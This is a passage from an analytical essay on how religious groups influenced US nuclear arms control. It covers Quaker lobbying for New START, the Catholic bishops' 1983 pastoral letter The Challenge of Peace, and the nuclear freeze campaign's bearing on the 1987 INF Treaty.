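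Culp kept a "swing list" of undecided senators. FCNL's *David Marshall Culp Jr. In Memoriam* says that constituents, senators and the White House based much of their advocacy on it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a separate arms control organization, wrote after his death that he had helped to guide the ratification. Council for Livable World's *New Start Treaty* (2010) does not mention FCNL or the list, but it describes how the administration and arms control groups traded reports on where senators leaned and what worried them, so a good list would have been valuable.

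FCNL also worked in the home states of undecided Republicans. Its director, Joe Volk, toured Maine, and three newspapers there endorsed the treaty around the time of his visit, according to Ploughshares' *Friends Committee on National Legislation On the Road to Push New START*. Culp went to Alaska and to Kentucky, the home state of the Republican leader, Mitch McConnell. Both Maine senators and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska voted for the treaty, while McConnell voted against it. This fits FCNL's claim, but Ploughshares has funded FCNL and so is not a neutral source. The undecided senators were also already open to persuasion.

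Other influences were much larger. The Council credits the defense secretary, senior officers, Senators John Kerry and Richard Lugar, and former Republican officials such as James Baker. The administration had contacted Senator Jon Kyl, a leading Republican critic, or his staff at least 30 times by mid-November, according to Arms Control Association's *Obama Pushes for Vote on New START* (2010). The administration also promised well over $100 billion for new missiles and bombers and more than $85 billion for warheads and their factories over a decade, as Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Approval of New START Moves Nuclear Arms Control Forward* (2010) recounts. So the treaty came with large spending on weapons the Quakers want to abolish.

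Even among religious groups, FCNL may not have mattered most. Culp himself told a reporter, in a story that ran in the Jesuit magazine America, that Catholics had been the most active and most important. Thirty bishops had contacted senators. Two White House aides said that officials took religious views "into account" when planning how to approach undecided senators. In the Catholic Review's version of the story, nobody interviewed said the treaty would have failed without the Catholic effort.

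With 97 senators voting, the treaty needed 65 votes, so seven supporters would have had to switch sides to defeat it. FCNL is unlikely to have been responsible for seven votes. It more likely helped by making a large campaign better informed, which could have decided a closer vote.

### What sustains these lobbies and what limits them

Long campaigns suit organizations that do not need quick victories. FCNL worked for decades on the issue of old authorizations for war in Iraq, and its teams campaigned for repeal in 2019 and 2021. Congress voted to repeal two of the authorizations, from 1991 and 2002, in late 2025. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Nuclear pacifism'* found in 1982 that most mainstream churches had taken up the issue of nuclear weapons only in the previous year or two, while Quakers and Mennonites had never stopped working on peace.

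The Quaker name also helps. Rachel Overstreet, who lobbies for FCNL on Native American issues, told Amor that legislators drop their preconceptions when she mentions the Quakers, and that they always ask about oats. But this goodwill gives a lobbyist access to legislators without obliging them to vote her way.

FCNL calls itself nonpartisan and dealt with 156 Republican and 215 Democratic offices in 2025. InfluenceWatch's critical profile, *Friends Committee on National Legislation*, describes its policies as left-of-center, and its domestic positions mostly are. In 2025 FCNL opposed the Republicans' main tax and spending law, which passed, and its annual report called the president authoritarian. Many of its supporters probably wanted it to speak that plainly. But a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, and quarrels over Medicaid or immigration make it harder for FCNL to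 approach the Republicans whose votes a treaty would require.

### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had proposed that both sides keep to its limits for another year, but President Trump declined, and his administration called for talks that would include China, according to Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). Allen Hester, who handles nuclear disarmament and Pentagon spending for FCNL, called the expiry a failure of leadership in an FCNL statement (2026). FCNL asked supporters to tell Congress to press for a new treaty. Headrick (2026) of the Service Committee made a similar appeal in *For the first time in decades, there are no limits*.

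Congress cannot negotiate a treaty, but it can hold hearings, refuse to fund new weapons or pass resolutions urging talks, like those FCNL and 17 interfaith organizations supported in 2024. FCNL's volunteers mostly work on other issues. None of the Advocacy Teams' yearly campaigns since 2015 has been about arms control with Russia, and FCNL's *2026 Report to Yearly Meetings* (2026) describes this year's campaign as opposing unlawful military action abroad and on American streets. FCNL's draft priorities for 2027–28 still include eliminating nuclear weapons.

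## Teaching documents: the United States Catholic bishops' 1983 letter on nuclear war

Quaker lobbyists worked on legislators, most of whom rejected their view of war. The Catholic bishops of the United States had a much larger audience, the country's roughly 50 million Catholics, and could address them as teachers. On 3 May 1983 they adopted *The Challenge of Peace*, a pastoral letter, which is a teaching document that bishops address to the Catholics of their country or diocese. They wanted to turn public opinion against the idea that anyone could fight and win a nuclear war. The letter took two and a half years to write and drew the White House into a long argument about targeting and first use of nuclear weapons. Surveys suggest that Catholics turned against military spending for about a year afterwards, although most of them probably never read the letter or heard a sermon about it.

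### The committee and its witnesses

After its general meeting in November 1980, the bishops' conference set up a committee of five under Joseph Bernardin, then Archbishop of Cincinnati. Its members included John O'Connor, who had been a rear admiral and chief of Navy chaplains, and Thomas Gumbleton, who had been president of Pax Christi USA, the American branch of a Catholic peace movement. Gumbleton told The Catholic Register that they were "at opposite ends of the spectrum." A text that both could accept would be hard to dismiss as one faction's work, and Bernardin reported in June 1982 that the committee had unanimously endorsed the first draft.

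Between July 1981 and July 1982 the committee met fourteen times. Its witnesses included two former defense secretaries, Harold Brown and James Schlesinger, theologians, and Gene Sharp, a scholar of nonviolent resistance. On 13 May 1982 the committee questioned Eugene Rostow, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The agency's record of the meeting is in the Reagan Library's *American Bishops on Nuclear Policy, 1982-1983 (3)* (2021). Rostow told the bishops that the greatest danger was Soviet nuclear blackmail rather than actual use of the weapons. Bishop George Fulcher asked why the Soviets would negotiate seriously if Washington first wanted parity and needed years to reach it. Rostow replied that the United States wanted equal deterrent power and could therefore fairly ask the Soviets to give up more.

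Bruce Russett, a political scientist, helped to write the first draft. The committee then spent three days going through it word by word and rewrote it, according to Bernardin's cover letter of June 1982. Bernardin sent the draft to every American bishop, the Holy See and several foreign bishops' conferences. Pax Christi USA's *40 years of the challenge of peace* (2023) describes the final text as a combination of drafts by its Disarmament Commission and by the conference's staff. Bernardin wrote at the time and mentions no Pax Christi draft, so his account is probably more reliable. According to *America*, the text grew from 66 pages to 150.

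### From just-war rules to nuclear weapons

*The Challenge of Peace* (1983), by the National Conference of Catholic Bishops, starts from just-war teaching, which presumes against war and permits it only under strict conditions. Two of the teaching's rules apply to how a war is fought. Discrimination forbids direct attacks on civilians, and proportionality forbids attacks whose likely harm outweighs the good they can achieve.

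The judgement on cities follows from the principle of discrimination. The Second Vatican Council, the worldwide meeting of Catholic bishops in 1962–65, had already condemned the destruction of whole cities. The American bishops added that the United States must not strike Soviet cities even after losing its own, and that no Christian could rightfully carry out an order to do so.

Attacks on military targets were harder to judge, because the principle of discrimination, which prohibits deliberate attacks on civilians, does not by itself forbid them. The bishops had learned that the American war plan identified 60 military targets within Moscow and 40,000 across the Soviet Union. Administration officials conceded to them that a large exchange limited to such targets would kill almost as many people as strikes on cities. The bishops concluded that such an attack could be disproportionate even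 if it was not aimed at civilians.

NATO, the Western military alliance, planned to use nuclear weapons if it was losing a conventional war in Europe. The bishops' case against first use depends on a prediction from several expert witnesses, who doubted that commanders could then keep the fighting limited. The bishops decided that this risk made starting a nuclear war unjustifiable on any scale. They accepted that NATO would need time to build other defenses, so they urged it to move toward a "no first use" policy while it did so. They were a little less firm on limited nuclear retaliation. They asked whether leaders would know what was happening during an exchange and whether computers would work properly, and they left the burden of proof on anyone who thought such a war could stay limited.

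The hardest question was deterrence, which John XXIII had left unsettled in *Pacem in terris*. In June 1982 John Paul II told the United Nations that deterrence based on balance could still be morally acceptable "in current conditions," as a step toward disarmament. War on the Rocks calls this a marked contrast with his predecessors. The bishops followed him in giving deterrence a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance." They held that nuclear weapons could serve only to prevent others from using theirs, and that the United States should have enough to deter but should not seek superiority. They also wanted it to judge each new weapon by whether it made disarmament more likely.

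These conditions led the bishops to oppose missiles that could destroy Soviet missiles in their silos but were themselves easy to hit, because such weapons are useful mainly in a first strike. In an endnote, they reported that several experts put the MX and Pershing II, two of the Reagan administration's new missiles, in this class. The bishops also supported a verifiable halt by both sides to the testing, production and deployment of new nuclear weapons. This was very close to the nuclear freeze, which voters in several states had endorsed in referendums in November 1982, though the bishops explained in another endnote that they had chosen their own words to avoid tying themselves to one political initiative.

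The bishops did not give all these judgements the same authority. The ban on attacking civilians binds Catholics in conscience, but the judgement on first use does not, because it relies on facts that people of good will may read differently. The bishops still expected Catholics to take it seriously. Because of this distinction, the moral rules would still stand if the military predictions turned out to be wrong. It also made it easy for Catholic officials to disagree, since the bishops' main objections to American policy were applications of the rules that did not bind anyone.

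### Pressure from the White House and advice from the Vatican

The administration was watching individual bishops before the first draft went out. In June 1982 Archbishop James Hickey of Washington, who had endorsed a freeze, issued his own letter on nuclear arms to an archdiocese where many people worked on nuclear policy. In a memo, an official at the arms control agency criticized it almost line by line, complaining that Hickey recommended a film by Physicians for Social Responsibility but no government publication. The official argued more persuasively that a freeze would preserve the threat of mutual destruction, which Hickey wanted to end, so the bishops ought to prefer the president's proposals for reductions.

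Clare Boothe Luce, a former ambassador, asked William Clark, the national security adviser and a Catholic, for his comments on the bishops' draft. In July the National Security Council staff drafted a reply for Clark, but the Reagan Library folder that holds it does not show whether he sent it. The folder is titled *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze*. "Active measures" were Soviet influence operations, but the staff did not accuse the bishops of being part of one in either their memo or the letter.

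The staff complained mainly that the bishops had ignored American arms proposals and misunderstood American strategy, which they said did not target Soviet civilians "as such." They also used the bishops' own argument against a no-first-use pledge. If any war between nuclear powers might escalate, the safest policy was to deter conventional war as well, and the pledge would weaken that deterrent. In the final text, the bishops responded by asking for stronger non-nuclear defenses. That meets the objection in principle, but it depends on governments paying for those defenses, and the bishops themselves thought the best coordinated effort unlikely.

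Clark made similar complaints publicly in a seven-page letter that reached the bishops during their November 1982 meeting. Christianity Today's *The Bishops Debate the Bomb* (1982) quotes him as finding "fundamental misreadings of American policies" in the second draft. According to Time's *Bishops and the Bomb*, the administration worried more that the bishops would strengthen the peace movement and build pressure for the West to disarm alone.

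On 18 and 19 January 1983 the Americans discussed the draft at the Vatican with bishops from Italy, France, West Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and Belgium, as NZPA-Reuter's *Catholic bishops end their N-summit* reported. Most of these countries relied on NATO's threat to use nuclear weapons first. According to Christianity Today's *Catholic Bishops Say “No” to Nuclear Arms*, the pope recommended that month that the committee separate official teaching from its practical application, a change that would be very useful to the first draft's critics in Washington.

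In the third draft, released in April, the committee replaced "halt" with "curb" in the passage on new nuclear weapons. "Halt" was the freeze campaign's demand, so the change looked like a concession to the White House. The bishops restored "halt" at their May meeting in Chicago and then approved the letter by 238 votes to 9.

Christianity Today credits Reagan's officials with two revisions in the final text, which acknowledged the administration's interest in arms control and noted its opposition to targeting civilians. These revisions changed how the bishops described American policy but not how they judged it. The bishops in turn obtained a written statement of targeting policy from Clark in January 1983, which they quoted in an endnote. But the administration did not change course. It began deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany later that year, and NATO has never adopted a no-first-use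 policy.

The drafts also helped mobilize the other side. In a December 1982 letter held by the Reagan Library, the National Association of Evangelicals told a White House aide that a Reagan speech to its convention could be "strategic politically." It noted that the National Council of Churches was already on the left and described the Catholic bishops as "drifting." Reagan accepted, and in March 1983 he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and urged the evangelicals to speak out against the freeze.

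### The critics' case

Michael Novak, a Catholic writer, organized the main lay response, a counter-letter called "Moral Clarity in the Nuclear Age." Crisis Magazine's *A Letter from Catholic Clergy and Laity* reports that the drafters sent the counter-letter to more than 200 people for comment and gave copies to Bernardin and the Vatican. Novak's central objection was that deterrence requires an intention to use the weapons. It works only if the enemy expects retaliation, so, as he put it in 1982, "you have to will to use it." If Catholics may not intend to use the weapons, they cannot sincerely support the threat, and a threat that nobody means may fail.

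The bishops avoided this trap by declining to rule out every possible use. They forbade intending any use that would break the rules of discrimination or proportionality, and expressed "profound skepticism" about whether any use could be moral. That leaves room for a use that breaks neither rule, though they never described one. They also observed that a potential attacker must fear accidental escalation, and that this fear deters regardless of what American leaders intend. This second answer is stronger because it does not require anyone to plan an immoral act. The first is weak because, if some nuclear use is permissible, the government needed to know which, and if none is, it is hard to see how the bishops could accept the threat even temporarily. Opponents of all nuclear weapons pressed them on this last point and asked them to condemn deterrence outright.

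Edward Rowny, a Catholic who was Reagan's chief negotiator on strategic arms, raised a different objection. He argued that a small deterrent force could threaten only cities, the one target the Church had clearly condemned. He considered accurate weapons aimed at military forces more moral. The bishops replied that such weapons make the other side fear for its own missiles and may tempt it to fire first. Both points are sound, and just-war rules are hard to apply here because aiming at cities breaks the rule on civilians, while aiming at missiles may make war more likely.

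Philip Hannan, Archbishop of New Orleans and a wartime paratroop chaplain, told the Chicago meeting that if the Allies had followed the bishops' reasoning, they would never have attacked German cities and the Nazis would have won. The bishops accepted that their reasoning ruled out such attacks, and wrote that they recalled the incendiary bombing of the Second World War "with horror." Hannan's claim that the Nazis would have won assumes that bombing cities decided the war, which historians dispute.

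George Weigel, another Catholic writer, argues in a Denver Catholic column that Reagan understood better than many churchmen that the Cold War could be won, and that the nuclear danger would ease when the Soviet system collapsed. A column on Catholic Exchange adds that liberal arms controllers had considerable influence on the bishops, although Reagan was the one who wanted to abolish the weapons. Events gave this case some support. Crisis Magazine's *ten years after the bishops again on war and peace* recounts that by 1989 David Hollenbach, a Jesuit who had vigorously defended the letter, found it "already dated" because of Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms.

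But the bishops had to judge the danger as it stood in 1983, when nobody could count on a Soviet collapse, and a gamble that succeeded may still have been reckless. The weapons also outlasted the Soviet Union. Weigel's argument counts more against the bishops' detailed advice on missiles than against their rules on killing civilians, and they had warned that the two carried different authority. In June 1988 they issued a follow-up statement, which Bullert (1989) attacked as moral disarmament in *Catholic Bishops and Strategic Defense*, written for the Heritage Foundation.

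### Whether Catholics changed their minds

The best evidence comes from the political scientist Kenneth Wald's *Religious Elites and Public Opinion* (1992), which used the General Social Survey. The survey interviews a new sample of Americans each time and asks whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on "the military, armaments and defense." The 1983 interviews came before the bishops' vote in Chicago, and the 1984 interviews about a year later.

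Andrew Greeley, a priest and sociologist, had already reported a 20 percent increase in Catholic opposition to weapons spending between the two surveys. Wald also found a sharp reaction among Catholics, strongest among those with close ties to the church. This reversed the pattern in most earlier studies, which had found devout Catholics more nationalist than others. Catholic opinion on domestic spending hardly moved, so a general shift to the left does not explain the change.

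The letter's effect on Catholic opinion did not last. In a 1985 Gallup poll, Catholics were 5 percent more likely than Protestants to think that the United States spent too much on defense. The gap had been about that size before the letter.

The wording of the question makes the size of the 1984 change uncertain. That year the survey split its sample into three groups and asked only one the original question. The second group heard "national defense" and the third "strengthening national defense." Greeley used only the first group, which probably included little more than a hundred Catholics, so his figure could be off by ten points in either direction. Wald found that the second wording drew the same answers as the first, and he combined those two groups and dropped the third. His percentages differed only slightly from Greeley's.

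Henry Kenski and William Lockwood found a significant gap between Catholics and Protestants only on the original wording, and concluded that the two groups did not differ on defense spending. Wald replied that the original question was better because it was more specific. Given the pattern among committed Catholics, he is probably right that opinion changed, but a change that depends this much on phrasing was not a deep one. He also conceded that the question measures views on military spending in general, while the bishops wrote mainly about nuclear weapons. Newspapers had covered the debate over the drafts for months before the 1983 interviews, so the "before" figure may already include part of the effect.

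### How few Catholics heard about it in church

While the bishops were drafting the letter, the political scientist Stanley Hoffmann told Time that it would have little long-term effect if it ended up in a file cabinet. Some dioceses worked to prevent that. Bishop Kenneth Untener of Saginaw, Michigan, distributed 18,000 copies of a draft to Catholics, Lutherans and 200 other churches. The newspaper of the Archdiocese of Indianapolis (1983) printed the whole final text. *Catholic Schools, Officials Discuss Nuclear Issues* (Heard, 1983) reported that Catholic educators put the letter on the program of their national meeting that April.

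The letter spread poorly through parishes. Wald cites a survey in the diocese of Richmond, Virginia, in which only 10 percent of parishioners had learned of the letter from the pulpit. Four years after the vote, fewer than a third of Catholics volunteered that they were familiar with it. In a 1989 survey, 28 percent of Catholics had heard their pastor speak about nuclear disarmament, about the same share as among Protestants and the lowest for any of six political issues. More than 70 percent had heard their clergy speak about abortion.

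The abortion figure shows that priests did not simply avoid politics. They spoke often about abortion, on which they had a settled message and, by 1989, many years of practice. On nuclear weapons, the bishops' conference acted only as a clearing-house for information, according to one of its officials, and supplied no programs or guidelines for discussing the letter. The Black churches that mobilized the American South had relied on pastors addressing their own congregations, and that step was missing here.

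Wald points out that some Catholics may have absorbed the bishops' ideas from the news without knowing their source. Studies he cites found that knowing the source made people neither more nor less likely to accept the message. If so, the bishops' standing mattered mostly because it brought them press coverage and meetings with officials, and much less because Catholics deferred to it.

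## Mass campaigns through congregations: the nuclear freeze and its effect on arms control

The nuclear freeze campaign called for a joint American and Soviet halt to the arms race. Unlike the Catholic bishops, who began at the top of their church and had trouble reaching the parishes, its campaigners worked up from town meetings, congregations and union branches to Congress. In 1982 about a third of the American electorate could vote on the proposal, and most of those who voted approved it. The two governments never adopted the freeze, but in 1987 they signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. Historians still disagree about how much the campaign contributed to that treaty.

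### How the Call became a mass campaign

Randall Forsberg, who wrote the proposal, had worked at a peace research institute in Stockholm and founded her own institute in Massachusetts in 1979. That December she spoke to Mobilization for Survival, an antinuclear coalition. The coalition's main backers included the American Friends Service Committee; the Fellowship of Reconciliation, an interfaith pacifist group; and Clergy and Laity Concerned, which had begun as a religious protest against the Vietnam War. All three were already asking the United States to stop making and deploying nuclear weapons, whatever the Soviet Union did. According to Wittner, who interviewed her, Forsberg told the meeting that most Americans would agree with them if they asked both countries to stop.

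In April 1980 the three groups and Forsberg's institute published her four-page *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*. Forsberg and a colleague planned to win over peace groups first, then large national organizations, then the general public, and to bring the issue into elections only at the end.

Mark Hatfield, a Republican senator from Oregon, proposed a nuclear freeze in 1979 as an amendment to SALT II, an arms treaty then before the Senate. According to Sojourners' *Christians Ended the Arms Race Once; Let's Do It Again* (2026), written by veterans of the movement, a former Hatfield aide joined a Christian magazine, and its editor, Jim Wallis, told the peace organizer Randall Kehler about the idea. Kehler was a practicing Quaker who had spent 22 months in prison for refusing to cooperate with the Vietnam draft. He and other volunteers collected more than 12,000 signatures to put a freeze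 on the ballot in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts. In November 1980 it won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted on it. Reagan carried 33 communities in the area, and 30 of them backed the freeze.

The campaign held its first national conference in March 1981 and chose Kehler as coordinator. The organizers turned down office space from East Coast peace groups and set up in St. Louis because they wanted to look mainstream. Kleidman (1994), in *Volunteer Activism and Professionalism in Social Movement Organizations*, counts 1,800 local chapters with 45,000 to 72,000 volunteers, roughly ten times as many as SANE had during the campaign against nuclear testing. Foundations and large donors helped raise the national budget to $1.3 million a year, which paid for 25 staff.

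In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings voted for a nuclear freeze. On 12 June nearly a million people rallied in New York, in the largest political demonstration the country had seen, and campaigners delivered more than 2.3 million signatures to the American and Soviet missions at the United Nations. That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties. About 60 percent of the more than 18 million people who voted on it were in favor, and Arizona was the only state to reject it.

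Support for a freeze averaged 72 percent across five polls in 1983, with 20 percent against, almost the same as in 1982. Kemper's *More Than a FREEZE* draws on a study of the polls by Michael Hogan and Ted Smith, which found that people wanted a freeze only if both sides stopped and the two arsenals were equal, and that much of the support depended on confidence in verification. In 1984, 85 percent of Americans thought the Soviet Union was hostile and untrustworthy. Opinion on nuclear weapons had scarcely changed since the Second World War, so the campaigners had converted few people. Their simple demand matched what most Americans already thought, which explains why the campaign grew so fast. But the conditions on this support left the campaign vulnerable, since opponents only had to argue that the Soviets were ahead or would cheat.

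Reagan also unintentionally helped the freeze campaign. Members of his administration talked openly about fighting a nuclear war, and in August 1981 he announced the production of neutron bombs, which kill mainly by radiation. The political scientist David Meyer describes antinuclear movements as episodic, with peaks that follow changes in world politics, technology and strategy.

### What the churches contributed

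Religious groups mattered most at the start. Three of the four publishers of the Call were religious organizations, and they gave Forsberg, a researcher with a new institute, a network of organizers she lacked. Kehler's Quaker background and the link through *Sojourners* also connect religious activists to the first ballot. But President Lyndon Johnson had already suggested a freeze in the 1960s, so secular peace groups might well have taken up the idea later.

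In California, Jo and Nick Seidita began organizing through the Unitarian Universalists, a liberal religious denomination, in December 1980, after reading about the Massachusetts vote. Within eight months, 84 groups had joined them. Harold Willens, a millionaire who supported the Democrats, later took over much of the direction, and the campaign spent about $2 million on advertising, including a commercial with the actors Paul Newman and Jack Lemmon. The measure passed by 52 percent to 48. Because the margin was so narrow, the advertising may have mattered as much as the volunteers.

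Wittner writes that, nationally, every major religious body except the fundamentalist denominations endorsed the freeze. He includes the Roman Catholic Church, which overstates the Church's support, because the bishops had deliberately kept their letter separate from the campaign. L. Bruce van Voorst's *Churches and nuclear deterrence* (1983) describes the Protestant effort as fragmented and American Jews as mostly reluctant to take part, although the main body of Reform synagogues was active.

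A national assembly's endorsement did not necessarily reach local congregations. The northern Presbyterian church endorsed the Call in 1981, and two years later one of its committees produced a study guide for congregations whose governing councils had signed on, which helped people who already agreed, according to the Presbyterian Historical Society's *The nuclear freeze*. David Erickson, a Presbyterian pastor who led an interfaith peace group in New Jersey, admitted in Time's *Religion* that on nuclear weapons the churches were "quite a bit ahead of the people." A poll by the National Association of Evangelicals found that few evangelical churches offered any forum on war and peace, according to Christianity Today's *A New Program Will Help Churches Study War and Peace*.

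Church leaders seem to have had little effect on whether people liked the idea of a freeze, and evangelicals provide a rough test. Their leaders were divided. Their national association gave Reagan a platform to speak against the freeze in 1983, and Jerry Falwell, who led the conservative Moral Majority, ran full-page newspaper advertisements attacking it. Billy Graham, the best-known evangelical preacher, spoke in favor. Evangelicals still backed the freeze by more than three to one, about the same margin as other Americans.

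J. Ronald Newlin thought Protestant churches had more moral authority than the secular campaign and were more accessible to conservative middle America. He saw the freeze as the one position that both liberal and conservative church members could support, and he doubted that churches could then lead them to support disarmament.

Other groups gave the freeze campaign expertise and support that churches could not. Physicians for Social Responsibility explained what a nuclear explosion does to people, and the Union of Concerned Scientists vouched for the proposal as arms control. Roger Molander, a former National Security Council official, organized a week of lectures, films and vigils in 650 communities in April 1982. Twenty-five national unions endorsed the freeze. The Presbyterian Peace Fellowship was one of many organizers of the New York rally, but it is impossible to tell from the size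 of the crowd how many people came because of a church.

### The White House counter-campaign

Some of the best evidence of the campaign's strength comes from officials who were trying to defeat it. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* draws on their files at the Reagan Library. William Clark, the national security adviser, wrote in April 1982 that the freeze might be the administration's most important national security "opportunity and challenge." His deputy, Robert McFarlane, chaired a group with members from the CIA, the Pentagon and the State Department. McFarlane later told Wittner that he ordered its members and their deputies to make at least four appearances each within thirty days. At every stop they had to speak at a college, to a civic group, on drive-time radio and on another talk show.

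Red Cavaney, who worked in the White House office that dealt with outside groups, wrote on 16 April that the moral argument would help mobilize activist clergy and churchgoers. He considered their "thoughtful moral weight" critical to the campaign's success and advised colleagues not to mock people who believed in the freeze. His assessment is good evidence that churches made the campaign harder to dismiss, because he was an opponent writing in private. It was also a forecast made before the big events of that year, and his job was to watch such groups.

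The White House tried to draw religious supporters away from the freeze by raising other issues. In White House files, Jon Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?*, found officials who treated the freeze as an election problem and never seriously considered it as a policy. An unsigned memo of December 1982 in the same files advised answering the Catholic bishops with the abortion issue, since Republicans had just lost seven percent of the Catholic vote compared with 1980. Unemployment had reached 10.8 percent by the end of 1982, however, so it is impossible to tell how many Catholics had left the Republicans over nuclear weapons.

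Reagan also claimed that foreign agents had helped start the campaign. The FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed or manipulated it.

On 23 March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, had recommended the technology to him in July 1982, partly as an answer to supporters of the freeze. Maar argues that the plan took away the campaign's momentum. Reagan could now promise safety from nuclear weapons, while the freeze would leave both arsenals in place.

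This is only part of the explanation. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982 but passed one by 278 to 149 in May 1983, several weeks after Reagan's announcement. Maar's other explanation, that politicians adopted the campaign's popular language and weakened its demand, fits better. The House resolution was not binding and left the two governments to decide when and how to stop. Later in May the House released $625 million for testing and deploying the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, which increased distrust of Moscow, and that autumn the Senate rejected the freeze.

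The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, and its supporters raised $6 million and recruited 25,000 volunteers for that year's elections, but Reagan won 49 states. According to Kemper, the campaign had exhausted its money and volunteers. Press coverage had already fallen sharply after 1983. The campaign merged with SANE in 1987.

### Whether protest changed American policy

Wittner argues in Boston Review that the campaign succeeded despite these defeats. He writes that the Reagan administration had little interest in arms control when it took office. By November 1981 it included 32 members of the Committee on the Present Danger, a group that had led the opposition to President Carter's arms control efforts. In April 1982, a month after senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought."

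Wittner uses memoirs and interviews to trace how public pressure reached the White House through Congress. Reagan wanted 200 MX missiles but got money for only 50. McFarlane told Wittner that the administration needed political support to get such money, and for that it needed "an arms control policy worthy of the name." Secretary of State George Shultz recalled Reagan saying in the autumn of 1983 that, if arms control remained a heated issue, he might visit the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and propose abolishing all nuclear weapons. Richard Wirthlin, who drafted Reagan's re-election plan, said that public fear of nuclear war was still "a huge vulnerability" in 1984.

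These witnesses had no obvious reason to flatter protesters, and several agree. But most were recalling events years later, and they often describe pressure from Congress, voters and European allies without separating them. Wittner tends to credit all of this pressure to the antinuclear movement. Jon Peterson objects that Wittner gives the movement too much credit for ending the arms race, since the freeze had lost its force before the 1984 election campaign and failed to influence policy in Reagan's second term.

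Jeffrey Knopf, who had organized students for the freeze and worked against the MX missile as an intern, reaches a narrower conclusion. *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (Knopf 2018) summarizes his doctoral research on whether such activism had made any difference. He found that protest could put arms control on the agenda. Reagan had meant to delay talks until he had modernized the American arsenal, but under pressure from the freeze he agreed to meet the Soviets sooner and hurried his officials into preparing proposals. Protesters had little influence over the details once serious negotiations began, but they could later help a president win Senate approval for a treaty.

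Knopf's case studies cover three waves of protest: against nuclear testing, against missile defenses in the late 1960s, and for the freeze. The protests against testing moved a test ban to the top of President Eisenhower's list of priorities. The freeze campaign had a less specific effect, getting the government to act on the nuclear danger but not in the way campaigners had asked.

Knopf (1998), in *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, statistically tested when the United States was willing to enter strategic arms talks during the Cold War. Using multivariate analysis, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding other measured factors constant, he found that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek talks. This is stronger evidence than an account of a single campaign because it includes periods with little protest. It cannot rule out an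 unmeasured cause, such as a frightening international crisis that leads people to protest and also makes a president want to negotiate.

The dates fit Knopf's view. Reagan proposed strategic arms reduction talks in May 1982, two months after the freeze resolution appeared in Congress. The United States and the Soviet Union did not sign the resulting treaty, START I, until 1991.

### Rival explanations for the 1987 missile treaty

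The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of December 1987 is harder to credit to the freeze campaign. Under it, both sides gave up their ground-based intermediate-range missiles, including the Soviet SS-20s aimed at Western Europe and the American cruise and Pershing II missiles that began arriving there in late 1983.

George H. W. Bush credited the American build-up for such treaties and said in 1992 that the government had not listened to "the nuclear freeze crowd." The argument for this view is serious. The Soviet Union rejected the "zero option," Reagan's 1981 offer to cancel planned American missiles if the Soviets removed theirs, but agreed after the American missiles were in place. If both sides had frozen deployment in 1982, the SS-20s would have stayed and the United States would have had no new missiles in Europe to trade for them.

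Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, and two of his senior colleagues denied that American strength had intimidated them. They had reason to deny it, but the deployments alone cannot explain why the Soviet Union waited four years and then gave up more than it received. Soviet forces removed 1,752 missiles and the Americans 859, according to Timmon Wallis's *How Boycott and Divestment Campaigns Helped Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*. A new leader with different aims better explains both the delay and the size of the concession.

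Several biographers stress Reagan's dislike of nuclear weapons. In 1945, as an actor, he had belonged to a group that wanted to abolish them, and in 1986 he welcomed Gorbachev's plan to do so, to the dismay of his advisers. Maar replies that this account neglects domestic politics, since Reagan left much of nuclear policy to aides who detested arms control. His beliefs probably made him readier than his staff to accept an agreement. But he had held them for decades, so they do not explain why his public language changed in the spring of 1982. Knopf suggests that the freeze may have helped prompt him to express them. If so, its influence was indirect, since his diary entry for the day of the New York rally does not mention the march.

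The evidence that protest influenced arms control is stronger for Europe than for the American freeze campaign. Reagan announced the zero option in November 1981, when many Americans had yet to hear of the freeze, and he later wrote that it came out of "the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe." Richard Burt, a State Department official, joked to a British campaigner that his side had taken the idea from the protesters' banners. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who devised the offer, expected the Soviets to refuse it, so at first it was mainly a way to calm the public. Shultz warned Reagan in late 1982 that the allies could not withstand the political pressure against the missiles unless Washington made reasonable offers. The Dutch government put off its decision on deployment until 1985.

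The early offer later limited Washington's options. In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped his demand that any missile agreement also restrict Reagan's missile shield. Shultz wrote that it would have been "political dynamite" for the United States to back out of eliminating the missiles after defending that position through years of protest. Politicians may have to keep a promise after the protests that prompted it have ended, which is the best answer to critics who point out that the marches were over by 1987.

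Timmon Wallis, a campaigner against nuclear weapons, argues instead that nothing changed in American nuclear policy between 1981 and 1984, and that consumer boycotts of weapons makers and local nuclear-free zones did more to produce the treaty. The timing of events fits his explanation better than Wittner's, but he concedes there is no direct evidence of how the divestment policies affected the industry.

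Public opinion also influenced Moscow. An aide's notes from a February 1987 Politburo meeting record Gorbachev describing his concession as a response to world opinion. These notes are better evidence than his later compliments to the peace movement, because he was talking to colleagues he needed to persuade. In an interview the following year, he credited physicians, scientists, ecologists and antiwar organizations with influencing his thinking. The list, as Wittner quotes it, does not include churches.

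Kemper takes a middle position, arguing that the campaign was one of several forces that strengthened an antinuclear consensus, which made the treaty possible. That seems right for American opinion. But Gorbachev's decision to make concessions mattered more for the treaty itself, and the Europeans influenced the American offer he accepted more than the freeze did.

### The freeze on the five results

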